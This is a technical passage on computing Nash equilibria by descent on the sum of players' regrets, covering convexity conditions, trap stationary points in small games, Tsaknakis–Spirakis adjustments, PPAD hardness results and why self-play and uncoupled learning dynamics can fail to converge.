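Hwang and Rey-Bellet also prove that every game splits uniquely into a zero-sum equivalent part and a common-interest part in which each player's payoffs average to zero whatever the others do. For the two friends, the common-interest part gives both of them 0.75 when they are together and −0.75 when they are apart. The remainder makes the opera 0.5 better for the opera lover and the football 0.5 better for the football fan, wherever the other goes. Alone, the remainder would have a convex distance, but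 adding the common-interest part makes the distance non-convex.

Suppose a game fails the test but would pass if the column player's payoff in each cell changed by at most δ. Any equilibrium of the altered game, played in the original game, leaves the row player with no regret and the column player with a regret of at most 2δ, so the harm is limited when δ is small. For the friends, the smallest possible δ is 1.5. The resulting bound of 3 is useless because neither of them could ever regret that much.

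The test also depends on the units of payoff. Suppose Even wins or loses two pennies while Odd still wins or loses one. Their best replies and the equilibrium stay the same, but the distance becomes |x| + 2|y| − xy. This is 0 when both players use fair coins and 2 when both always show heads. Halfway between, it is 1.25, so it isn't convex, because a convex function could be at most 1 there. Giving Even's regret half weight makes the distance convex again.

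*On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives a procedure that finds such a weight if there is one. In one example, a version of rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs fails the plain test but passes once the first player's payoffs are doubled. The procedure runs in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, and took 3.6 seconds on average to convert games with 10,000 actions per player into zero-sum games. Linear programming can then solve the zero-sum game exactly in polynomial time. So for finite two-player games, the convergence guarantee for distance descent covers only games that another method already solves efficiently.

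### Mixed motives with a convex distance

The condition covers more general-sum games when choices are continuous. The distance is convex whenever each player's payoff is convex in the others' strategies and the total payoff is concave. In a finite two-player game the total is bilinear, so it can be concave only if each entry of R + C is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's action. With continuous choices, the total can have enough downward curvature to stay concave even when the players' choices interact.

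Competition between two firms is an example. Suppose they produce quantities s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 12, and earn 12 − s₁ − s₂ on every unit. The first firm's profit, s₁(12 − s₁ − s₂), is linear in its rival's output. Its best reply is to produce (12 − s₂)/2, which earns (12 − s₂)²/4. The firms' total profit depends only on their combined output Q and equals Q(12 − Q), which is concave. The distance is therefore

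D = (12 − s₁)²/4 + (12 − s₂)²/4 − Q(12 − Q)

This is a convex quadratic function that reaches zero at s₁ = s₂ = 4, where each firm earns 16. The firms are not pure opponents, because each would earn 18 if both cut output to 3, although either could then earn more by raising its output alone. The distance is also smooth, so ordinary gradient descent with a suitable fixed step achieves the 1/T rate in Theorem 2. However, the theorem's stated assumption fails because each firm's profit is concave in its own output.

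Hwang and Rey-Bellet analyze another such game, a contest in which players pay for a better chance of winning a prize. The prize is fixed, but spending reduces the players' total earnings, so they could all gain by spending less. In a standard version, where each player's chance of winning equals their share of the spending, they find that the distance is strictly convex, which implies a single equilibrium. Mixed motives alone therefore do not rule out convexity.

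### Equilibria that lie apart

If a convex function is never negative and equals zero at two points, it equals zero everywhere on the line between them. A game with a convex distance therefore cannot have two equilibria with non-equilibrium strategies on the line between them. The friends' game has three separate equilibria, so its distance cannot be convex, no matter how a solver weights the two regrets.

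A simpler coordination game shows how the sum of regrets can rise and then fall between equilibria. Two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose each plays A with probability t, where t is at least 0.5. They match with probability t² + (1 − t)², and either could earn t by always playing A. The sum of regrets, calculated here from these payoffs, is 2(1 − t)(2t − 1).

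| Chance of A for both, t | Best reply earns | Each currently earns | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.531 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.781 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A convex distance would be zero throughout the last column. Goktas and Greenwald's introduction also wrongly includes potential games among those their faster convergence result covers. This coordination game is a potential game, because its players have the same incentives as they would if everyone received the same payoff. The result requires a property that would make the distance convex, and here it is not.

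Neither redefining the distance nor making a continuous, reversible change of coordinates can remove the hill if the distance is still zero at exactly the equilibria. The zeros of a convex distance form one connected set, and neither change can join separate equilibria. The same limit applies to attempts to find convexity in a neural network's weights or outputs.

A measure can become convex by leaving out some equilibria. Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, replace each player's best response with a single step along its gradient and add up the gains. They show that this sum is convex when the payoffs are quadratic. In the coordination game, let x and y again run from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning always A. Each player earns (1 + xy)/2, and a step of size η gives a total gain of η(x² + y²)/4. This is convex, but it is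 zero only at x = y = 0, where the players match half the time. It misses both equilibria where they always match, because it ignores the limits on x and y and counts the gains from stepping past them.

A distance can also fail to be convex in a game with just one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, let p and q now be the players' probabilities of cooperating. The distance is p + q + 2pq. It equals 1 at (p, q) = (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 1.5 at their midpoint, so it is not convex. The distance still falls whenever either player cooperates less, so descent leads to mutual defection.

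## Where descent on the distance stops short of equilibrium

The lack of convexity causes no problems in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can in other games. Without convexity, descent on the distance is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where both players may still have large regrets, even in a game that a person could solve immediately.

### What remains without convexity

Goktas and Greenwald prove a guarantee of this kind for games with smooth payoffs that are concave in each player's own strategy, a class that includes every finite game. They first smooth the distance by subtracting a penalty from what a player could gain by switching strategies. The penalty is α/2 times the squared size of the switch, where α is a positive constant. In matching pennies with α = 1, the V-shaped |x| + |y| becomes a smooth bowl, (x² + y²)/2, near the fair coin. The equilibria stay the same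 because a player with no regret still gains nothing by switching, and a player with some regret can still gain from a small enough switch, since the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the switch gets smaller.

Goktas and Greenwald's solver runs one loop inside another. The inner loop uses gradient ascent to approximate each player's best penalised reply, and the outer loop then updates all the strategies with one gradient descent step on the distance. After T outer steps, the smallest squared gradient norm is at most a constant multiple of 1/T, plus an error from the inexact replies. The theorem bounds the gradient at that point but not the distance. A zero gradient guarantees zero distance only if every stationary point is a global minimum, a property called invexity. Goktas and Greenwald also prove a faster result under the gradient dominance (PL) condition, which requires the squared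 gradient norm to be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. The distance then shrinks by a constant proportion per step.

In experiments, the solver sometimes did better than the theorem guarantees. In one family of two-player games with mixed motives, it reached an equilibrium in a sample run where an established method behaved erratically. The established method failed to converge in 93 of 100 trials. But the payoffs in this family are products of the two players' choices, so both choosing zero is always an equilibrium. Success there is weak evidence about games whose equilibria lie elsewhere.

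### Two games with an obvious answer

From here on, payoffs run from 0 to 1, so regret cannot exceed 1. The first game comes from *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021). Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first action** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
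| **Row plays second action** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second action earns 1 whatever the opponent does, and the first earns at most 0.5, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose the second. Let a and b be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their second actions. The row player's regret is (1 − a)(1 + b)/2, the column player's is (1 − b)(1 + a)/2, and the distance, which is their sum, is 1 − ab.

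At (0, 0), where both players always choose the first action, each has a regret of 0.5 and the distance is 1, its maximum in this game, but its gradient there is zero. If the row player shifts a small probability a to the second action, its own regret falls by a/2. The shift also lowers the column player's payoff by a/2, while the column player's best option still earns 1, so the column player's regret rises by the same amount and the distance doesn't change. The distance falls only if the column player also shifts some probability b, and then only by ab. If each player shifts by one percentage point, the distance falls by 0.0001.

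The function 1 − ab has a saddle at this point because it falls when a and b change in the same direction and rises when they change in opposite directions. Almost any nudge moves a solver away from it. Starting from a = b = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies both probabilities by 1.1, and the solver reaches the equilibrium after 73 steps.

Goktas and Greenwald's penalty makes this game harder to solve. It reduces the distance most at (0, 0), where the players would have to move furthest to reach their best responses, so the saddle there becomes a local minimum for every positive α. With α = 0.1, a solver that starts with a and b equal and below 1/11 returns to (0, 0).

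A small change to the payoffs produces a trap without any penalty:

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first action** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
| **Row plays second action** | 0.4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second action is again better against everything, and both players choosing it is again the only equilibrium. The row player's regret is now (1 − a)(0.4 + 0.6b), the column player's is (1 − b)(0.4 + 0.6a), and the distance is

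D = 0.8 + 0.2(a + b) − 1.2ab

At (0, 0) each player has a regret of 0.4. If the row player shifts a small probability a to its second action, its regret falls by 0.4a. But the column player then has more to gain from its own second action, so its regret rises by 0.6a and the total rises by 0.2a. The same happens if the column player moves, so (0, 0) is a strict local minimum. If both players move together, the distance changes as follows.

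| a and b | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.828 |
| 1/6 | 0.833 |
| 0.25 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0 |

The barrier around (0, 0) is only 0.033 high, but a solver that always reduces the distance will not cross it. Under continuous descent, a + b changes at a rate of 1.2(a + b) − 0.4 until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, so the sum shrinks if it starts below 1/3 and grows if it starts above. All starts below 1/3 end at (0, 0), and they form a triangle that covers 1/18 of the square of possible strategies. Players who each followed only their own payoffs would leave (0, 0) at once.

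Updating scores through softmax, as Wang and colleagues do, does not remove the trap. With two actions, softmax changes how fast each probability moves but not its direction, so both probabilities still fall whenever both are below 1/6. A solver that starts with equal probabilities avoids the trap because a = b = 0.5 is well outside the triangle. But if each player has nine identical copies of the first action, the second action starts with a probability of only 0.1, and the descent leads both players into the trap.

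Replacing the payoff 0.4 with any c between 0 and 0.5 also produces a trap. Each player's regret there is c, and the share of starting points that lead to the trap is ½((1 − 2c)/(1 − c))².

| c, and each player's regret in the trap | Share of starts that end there |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 5.6% |
| 0.49 | 0.08% |

In this family, the worse the trap, the less likely descent from a random start is to reach it, so a good average over random starts can hide failures.

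### Repairing a bad stationary point

In any two-player game, the two regrets at a stationary point of the distance sum to at most 1. If the column player moves a small fraction θ of the way to its best reply, its regret falls by θ times its current value. The row player's regret is convex in the column player's strategy and cannot exceed 1, so it rises by at most θ times the difference between 1 and its current value. At a stationary point the rise must be at least as large as the fall, so the regrets cannot sum to more than 1.

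One player's regret can make up almost all of that total. In one example, both players' first actions earn nothing. The row player's second action earns 1 if the column player also plays their second action and 0.9 otherwise, while the column player's second action earns 1 if the row player also plays their second action and 0.05 otherwise. The distance is then 0.95 + 0.05(a + b) − 1.05ab. The point (0, 0) is again a strict local minimum, and the row player's regret there is 0.9 out of a total of 0.95.

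The Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm avoids such lopsided results by descending on the larger of the two regrets instead of their sum. It first makes the regrets equal, then uses a linear program to find the direction in which the larger regret falls fastest, taking nearly best replies into account. These steps reach a nearly stationary point in polynomial time, where neither regret exceeds 1/2 by more than a small tolerance. A much simpler method due to Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou already guarantees 1/2. It starts with any action for the row player, finds the column player's best reply, and then finds the row player's best reply to that. The row player then plays each of its two actions with equal probability.

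The algorithm does better because it adjusts the stationary point afterwards. The linear program gives a best reply for each player, w for the row player and z for the column player. Let λ be the row player's gain from switching from its current strategy to w when the column player plays z, and let μ be the column player's gain from switching from its current strategy to z when the row player plays w. Each regret is at most λμ/(λ + μ) at the stationary point. At (w, z), the row player's regret is at most 1 − λ and the column player's is at most 1 − μ. The regrets at the stationary point can therefore be large only if λ and μ are both large, in which case the regrets at (w, z) are small. In both dominant-action games above, λ and μ are 1, so the adjustment moves directly from the stationary point to the equilibrium.

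The guarantee is weakest at intermediate values of λ and μ. When the two differ, the algorithm moves one player fully to its reply and the other only part of the way. The worst combination is about 0.81 and 0.58, where the stationary point and the adjusted strategies can both have a regret of 0.3393.

*On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* gives a game with three actions per player that attains this figure. The second action is always at least as good as the others, and both players choosing it is an equilibrium. The third action ties with the second while the opponent plays the first, but earns less once the opponent switches away from the first. The descent can stop with both players on the first action, which is strictly worse than the second whatever the opponent plays. If the linear program then returns the third action as the best reply,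 the row player ends up playing it 81% of the time, and the larger of the two players' regrets is still 0.3393. If the program had returned the second action instead, the adjustment would have found the equilibrium.

Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis kept the descent and refined the adjustment. In the difficult range, they move one player's strategy halfway to its best reply, compute the second player's best reply to the result, and mix that reply into the second player's strategy. This lowered the guarantee to 1/3, and the same tightness paper gives games on which their method does no better.

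The paper's experiments help explain why practical results are usually much better. Even on games built to reach 0.3393, descents from random starting points almost never ended at the bad stationary point. In most of the larger games that point was also unstable, so a small perturbation sent the algorithm to a distant and much better solution. Fictitious play typically reached a regret of about 0.001 on these games. The paper recommends perturbing a poor result slightly and continuing, then restarting elsewhere if the algorithm returns to the same place. A perturbation alone would not be enough in the second dominant-action game, where small displacements lead back to (0, 0), or in the stable worst cases that the experiments also found.

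In October 2026 the guarantee fell below 1/3. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, prove a bound of about 0.30954 for all two-player games. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Li and Li began the work after Davit Gondauri sent them a preprint with a bound 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3. Their algorithm still starts with the Tsaknakis–Spirakis descent but improves what follows by optimising over mixtures of the strategies the descent produces. A further refinement, listed in the references of *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026), lowers the bound to 0.30919. For symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives an algorithm with a bound of 3/10.

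These improvements come from the adjustment. Without it, a stationary point of the larger of the two players' regrets can still leave both players with a regret of 1/2. Even under the best new bound, a player could forgo three tenths of the payoff range.

### Why a fast general guarantee is unlikely

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any efficient method, including a better form of descent, can avoid bad stationary points in every game.

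End-of-Line is the standard hard problem in PPAD, the class that contains equilibrium computation. Two small circuits describe a vast network by computing the next and previous points for any given point, and each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given the start of one line of linked points, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but nobody knows a general method that avoids searching through exponentially many points.

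Finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even if ε only has to shrink like one over a polynomial in the number of actions. If distance descent brought the regrets below ε in every game, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the payoff table, it would solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, because each step takes only simple arithmetic on the table. Most researchers believe that some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, descent can't meet that bound in every game, but a method that always succeeds and sometimes takes extremely long is still possible.

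The same reasoning explains why traps like those above must exist. Descent quickly reaches nearly stationary points, and if every such point were an equilibrium to comparable accuracy, all problems in PPAD could again be solved efficiently.

A fixed error ε, such as 0.1, is a less demanding target. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game with N actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² of them. Trying all such combinations takes time of order N raised to that power. For a fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. The search is still impractical, because with 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1 the exponent is about 690.

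Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that no algorithm can do much better below some small fixed error, assuming that solving End-of-Line takes time roughly exponential in the size of its circuits (PPAD-ETH). That error is much smaller than 0.3, so the result doesn't settle whether 0.3 is near the limit for two players.

With more players, even weak approximations to equilibrium can be hard to find. Any set of strategies is a 1-equilibrium, since no regret can exceed 1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, prove under PPAD-ETH that for every fixed error below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an approximate equilibrium is quasi-polynomially hard. The problem stays hard even if the algorithm may ignore the regrets of any fixed fraction of the players less than 1. This bears directly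 on Wang and colleagues' method, which they designed for games with many players.

In 2026, AI systems overturned a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes exponential time in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, along with a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI produced a second refutation. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to a power of order n/√(log n). The saving is small, since √(log₂ n) is only about 4.5 for a million variables.

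PPAD-ETH still stands because its original wording already allows for speedups of this size, as Deng and colleagues point out. Results derived from ETH need more repair. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, which rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n.

Other AI results from 2026 point towards hardness. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture in its original form, though the paper still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis. The conjecture states that, for circuits whose gates each impose an approximate constraint, finding values that satisfy all but a small fixed fraction of the gates is already PPAD-hard. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium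 and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) had used this conjecture and a version of PPAD-ETH to show that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search is essentially optimal as the error shrinks. GPT-5.6 generated those results. If OpenAI's proof is correct, Golowich's result for games depends only on that version of PPAD-ETH.

### Estimating a distance from samples

In large games, the payoff table is too big to read, so a solver has to estimate the distance from sampled play, and the usual formula gives systematically wrong estimates. Suppose Even and Odd both toss fair coins, which is the equilibrium, and the solver samples one toss from each. The best reply to Odd's sampled toss always earns Even 1, although no reply earns more than 0 on average. The same error occurs for Odd, so the estimates average 2 when the true distance is 0.

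Gemp and colleagues replace the distance with a loss that a solver can estimate from samples without bias. If a player mixes all its actions at equilibrium, each action earns the same expected payoff. The loss therefore adds up, over all players and actions, the squared difference between an action's expected payoff and the unweighted average for that player's actions. In matching pennies it equals 2x² + 2y². A solver can estimate y² by multiplying two independent tosses from Odd, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For a fair coin the product is +1 or −1 equally often, so the estimates correctly average 0.

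Minimising this loss can miss equilibria in pure strategies, because unused actions may earn less there than the action played. In the second dominant-action game, the loss is lowest at the trap (0.16) and highest at the equilibrium (1). Gemp and colleagues therefore add the bonus for randomising, with weight τ. Every action then keeps some probability, so minimising the loss can find the modified game's equilibria.

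The bonus must also be large enough to remove the trap. For the second game, a calculation with τ = 0.1 still gives a local minimum where both players choose the second action only 21% of the time. Any τ above 0.15 eliminates this minimum. Just above 0.15, the distortion is slight, since both players choose the second action more than 99% of the time at the modified equilibrium. Someone solving an unfamiliar game would not know the right value in advance.

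In experiments without the bonus, stochastic gradient descent on this loss was competitive with established methods. It did particularly well on a modified version of Shapley's game, a three-action game known for making learning algorithms cycle. It had more trouble with Blotto, in which players divide a budget among several battlefields. With three and four players and up to 286 actions each, the regret became low but did not reach zero. Gemp and colleagues attribute this to saddle points.

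They also examined stationary points in small games, each made by sampling six fixed policies per player from a larger game. Points with high regret tended to have more downhill directions and were less often local minima. Researchers have found a similar pattern in neural network training, where it helps to explain why gradient descent works so well. The pattern is encouraging for descent on the distance too, but it is only a tendency. The second dominant-action game has a local minimum at a regret of 0.4.

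Gemp and colleagues prove convergence to approximate equilibria from any starting point, using a search that divides the strategy space into ever finer cells and samples the promising ones more often. The proof requires the modified game's equilibria to be isolated from one another. Convergence also slows quickly as the game grows. For two players with ten actions each, the part of the error that shrinks with sampling falls roughly as the 24th root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about 17 million times as many samples.

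Multiplying two random samples makes these estimates highly variable, as Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*. A later loss, the Nash Advantage Loss (Meng and co-authors, 2025), reduces this noise because it needs only one sample. It compares each action's payoff with a reference average and treats those payoffs as constants when calculating the slope. The slope is zero exactly when all of a player's actions earn the same payoff, including the bonus.

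When the payoffs are treated as constants, each player's slope also no longer includes the effect of its move on anyone else's regret, the effect that created the trap at (0, 0). The slope is now that of the player's own payoff plus the bonus, apart from an amount that is the same for all of the player's actions and so doesn't affect their probabilities. Descent on the Nash Advantage Loss is therefore independent gradient ascent with a bonus for randomising.

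## How self-play differs from descent on the distance

Independent gradient ascent, the idealised form of self-play, lacks one term that distance descent has. As before, let R and C be the row and column players' payoff tables, and p and q their mixed strategies. The row player earns pᵀRq on average, so under independent gradient ascent p moves in the direction

Rq

which lists what each of the row player's actions earns against q. Distance descent moves p in the direction

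Rq + C(q − e)

where e is the column player's best response to p. The first part lowers the row player's own regret. The second part lowers the column player's regret, which is pᵀC(e − q). It shifts the row player towards actions against which the column player's current strategy does well compared with e, even if the row player earns less from those actions.

This second part creates the trap at (0, 0) in the second dominant-action game. Without this part, independent gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1 takes both players from (0, 0) to the equilibrium in 16 steps, and no other starting point takes longer.

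The extra term is zero if the column player is already playing its best response, because q then equals e. Otherwise, calculating it requires the column player's payoffs. An agent in self-play usually receives only its own reward, so it cannot follow a direction that includes this term.

Zero-sum games are an exception, because C is then −R and a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own. The terms containing q cancel, which leaves the direction Re. The row player improves against the opponent's best response instead of the opponent's current strategy. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an algorithm, exploitability descent, for games with many moves and hidden information. The paper proves that if both players in a two-player zero-sum game follow the algorithm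 at the same time, they locally minimise the sum of regrets. In general-sum games the terms don't cancel, and exploitability descent and distance descent are different procedures.

### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies Even earns xy and Odd earns −xy, where x and y are their leans towards heads. One step of independent gradient ascent with learning rate h replaces x with x + hy and y with y − hx. Squaring and adding the new values gives

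(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

so each step multiplies the gap √(x² + y²) between the players' strategies and the fair coins by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1 that is only half a percent per step, but after 100 steps the gap is about 1.64 times as large. Players who start at x = 0.5 and y = 0 go round the fair coins about once every 63 steps, and their gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.82 by step 100. Some 40 steps later they run into the limits on x and y, and from then on they circle along the edges. A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

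In self-play, Even leans towards heads because Odd does, Odd then switches to tails, and Even follows. Distance descent instead moves each lean straight towards zero until the leans are within about one step of the fair coin, where the kink described earlier keeps them from settling.

So distance descent succeeds in matching pennies, where self-play fails, but self-play can succeed where distance descent fails in the second dominant-action game. The two procedures can also reach different equilibria of the same game. In the coordination game, where both players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, each earns (1 + xy)/2 on average. Suppose both start with a lean of 0.3 towards A. Under independent gradient ascent, each lean grows because the other is positive, until both players always choose A and earn 1. The best-response distance in this game is (|x| + |y|)/2 − xy, which falls as the two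 leans shrink from 0.3. Distance descent therefore takes the players to the equilibrium where both toss fair coins and earn only 0.5 on average.

The third of the five claims needed to get from Theorem 2 to self-play is that agents raising their own payoffs move roughly in the direction that lowers the sum of regrets. These examples show that this fails even with two players and two actions each, so any guarantee for self-play has to come from a theory of self-play.

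### Two players with two actions

For games of this size the theory is nearly complete. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed independent gradient ascent with infinitesimally small steps. Their classification depends on two numbers. The first, u, is the sum of the row player's payoffs in the top-left and bottom-right cells minus the sum of its other two payoffs. It measures how much the row player's preference for its first action grows as the column player shifts towards its own first action. The second, u′, is calculated in the same way from the column player's payoffs.

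If u and u′ have the same sign, the players settle at an equilibrium on the edge of the strategy square, except from exceptional starting points such as a mixed equilibrium. Both numbers are 3 for the two friends, −1 in the original prisoner's dilemma and 0.6 in the second dominant-action game, so self-play settles in all three. It also settles if either number is zero. If the signs differ, as in matching pennies, where u is 4 and u′ is −4, one player tries to match the other's action while the other tries to avoid a match. The strategies then move along ellipses around the point where both players are indifferent. If this point is inside the strategy square, they generally circle it forever.

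Singh and colleagues prove that the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium even when the strategies circle. They also sketch why the same holds for finite steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

This is weaker than it may sound. When the strategies in matching pennies move around a circle of radius r, the payoff xy averages zero, its equilibrium value, but the sum of regrets, |x| + |y|, never falls below r. An evaluator who checked only average scores would miss that, at every moment, an opponent who knew the current strategies could exploit at least one of the players.

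### Payoffs without a common landscape

Ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps cannot cycle, because each step lowers the same function. In self-play, each player follows the gradient of a different function, and there is usually no single function whose gradient combines the players' separate updates. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, attribute much of the difficulty to this difference. They point out that the van der Pol oscillator can arise as the gradient dynamics of a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system as those of a three-player game.

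Potential games do have a common function, and self-play climbs it. Even there, gradient learners miss some equilibria. In the coordination game, they miss the one where both players flip fair coins, because a slight common lean towards A or B grows until the players always match. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for smooth payoffs and small enough learning rates, learners starting at random have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that is a strict saddle of the dynamics, meaning one that repels them in some directions and attracts them in others. This does no harm in the coordination game, where the missed equilibrium is the worst one. It matters more in linear-quadratic games, a standard test for multi-agent reinforcement learning, where Mazumdar and colleagues found the global equilibrium was a saddle in many randomly generated cases.

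Self-play can also settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of zero-sum games in which this happens, and one member is easy to check. Two players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the second player receives

x² + 2xy + y²/2

from the first. When x = 0, the second player receives y²/2, so y = 0 is its worst choice, and switching to 1 or −1 would gain it 0.5. Yet independent gradient ascent with small steps spirals into (0, 0) from nearby. If the second player moves to a positive y, the first player responds by moving x towards −y, and the second player's payoff then slopes back towards zero.

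Distance descent also goes to (0, 0) here, because the sum of regrets, x² + 2|x| + y²/2 + 1/2, is smallest there. But the final value of 0.5 shows that the players have not reached an equilibrium, and no pair (x, y) in this game is one. Independent gradient ascent doesn't produce this value, so it looks like success when the strategies stop changing.

This failure requires a payoff that curves upward in a player's own choice. In finite games where players adjust their probabilities directly, each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, so a player with any regret can still improve by following its gradient. If independent gradient ascent settles in such a game, it must therefore be at an equilibrium.

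### Learners who know only their own payoffs

There is a general obstacle to stopping the circling with a cleverer rule than gradient ascent. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's movement depends on everyone's strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule of a certain type converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium.

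The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time, where a player's movement depends smoothly and only on the current strategies. Convergence means that the equilibrium attracts nearby strategies exponentially fast. The theorem holds even if a player moves in a direction that lowers its own payoff.

One of their proofs uses a game with three players in a ring, each of whom wants to show the opposite side of a coin from the next player. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins. Suppose players 2 and 3 do so while player 1 shows heads 51% of the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs makes these strategies the only equilibrium, so a convergent rule has to leave player 1 at 51% in the changed game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot adjust player 1's strategy based on player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1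 at 51% in the original game, where these strategies are not an equilibrium.

The same argument applies to every player, so near the equilibrium no player corrects its own deviation. An equilibrium attracts nearby strategies in this way only if these self-corrections sum to a negative number, and here they sum to zero. Independent gradient ascent in matching pennies has the same problem, since Even's step hy doesn't depend on x.

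The difficulty is that a player at a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between its own actions. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, ask what would motivate the player to choose the exact mixture that makes its opponents indifferent, without knowing their payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell list some restricted families of games in which uncoupled rules do converge: two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. They note that knowing the family may reveal the other players' payoffs. Exploitability descent relies on this when it replaces C with −R.

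Memory and randomness also weaken the obstacle. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play are certain to reach a pure equilibrium in the long run whenever one exists. According to the survey of earlier work in Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong's *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), reacting only to the current period is not enough in general, while finite-memory experimentation can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game. In these procedures, players search through strategies until nobody has a reason to switch, which is hopeless in practice when the space of strategies is huge.

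Toonsi and Shamma study a deterministic kind of memory, in which each player keeps extra internal variables, such as a forecast of its payoffs. They show that for any finite game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium (one in which every action has positive probability), some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby strategies, under a mild regularity condition. They also show that no single rule works for every such game, by constructing pairs of games in which any rule that learns the fully mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other.

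Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem does not strictly apply to actual self-play runs, because they use random sampling and often keep past opponents. But the theorem does imply that a proof of convergence for self-play in general games would have to rely on those features. No such proof is possible for an idealised model that omits them, such as independent gradient ascent.

### Does knowing everyone's payoffs help?

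Distance descent is not uncoupled, so that theorem does not apply to it, but other results limit it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allow the rule to use every player's payoffs. They consider a two-player game with three actions per player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. A convergent rule, in their sense, leaves every equilibrium in place and has a continuous progress measure that falls everywhere else and takes a single value along the loop. They prove that no continuous rule can do this in that game. Roughly, such a rule would have to shrink the strategy space onto the loop, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the strategy space does not.

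This game is unusual, since in almost all games the equilibria are isolated points. Milionis and colleagues show that when equilibria are isolated, a convergent rule exists in which the players move straight towards an equilibrium chosen in advance. Their speed is proportional to the sum of regrets, so they stop at any equilibrium. The rule is useless for finding an equilibrium because one must already be known.

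In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) therefore ask whether any convergent rule has steps that are quick to compute. They conjecture that none exists unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. As a partial result, they prove that if a convergent rule has such steps and a quickly computable progress measure falls at every step, then PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems within PPAD that continuous local search can solve in principle. Researchers generally expect the two classes to differ.

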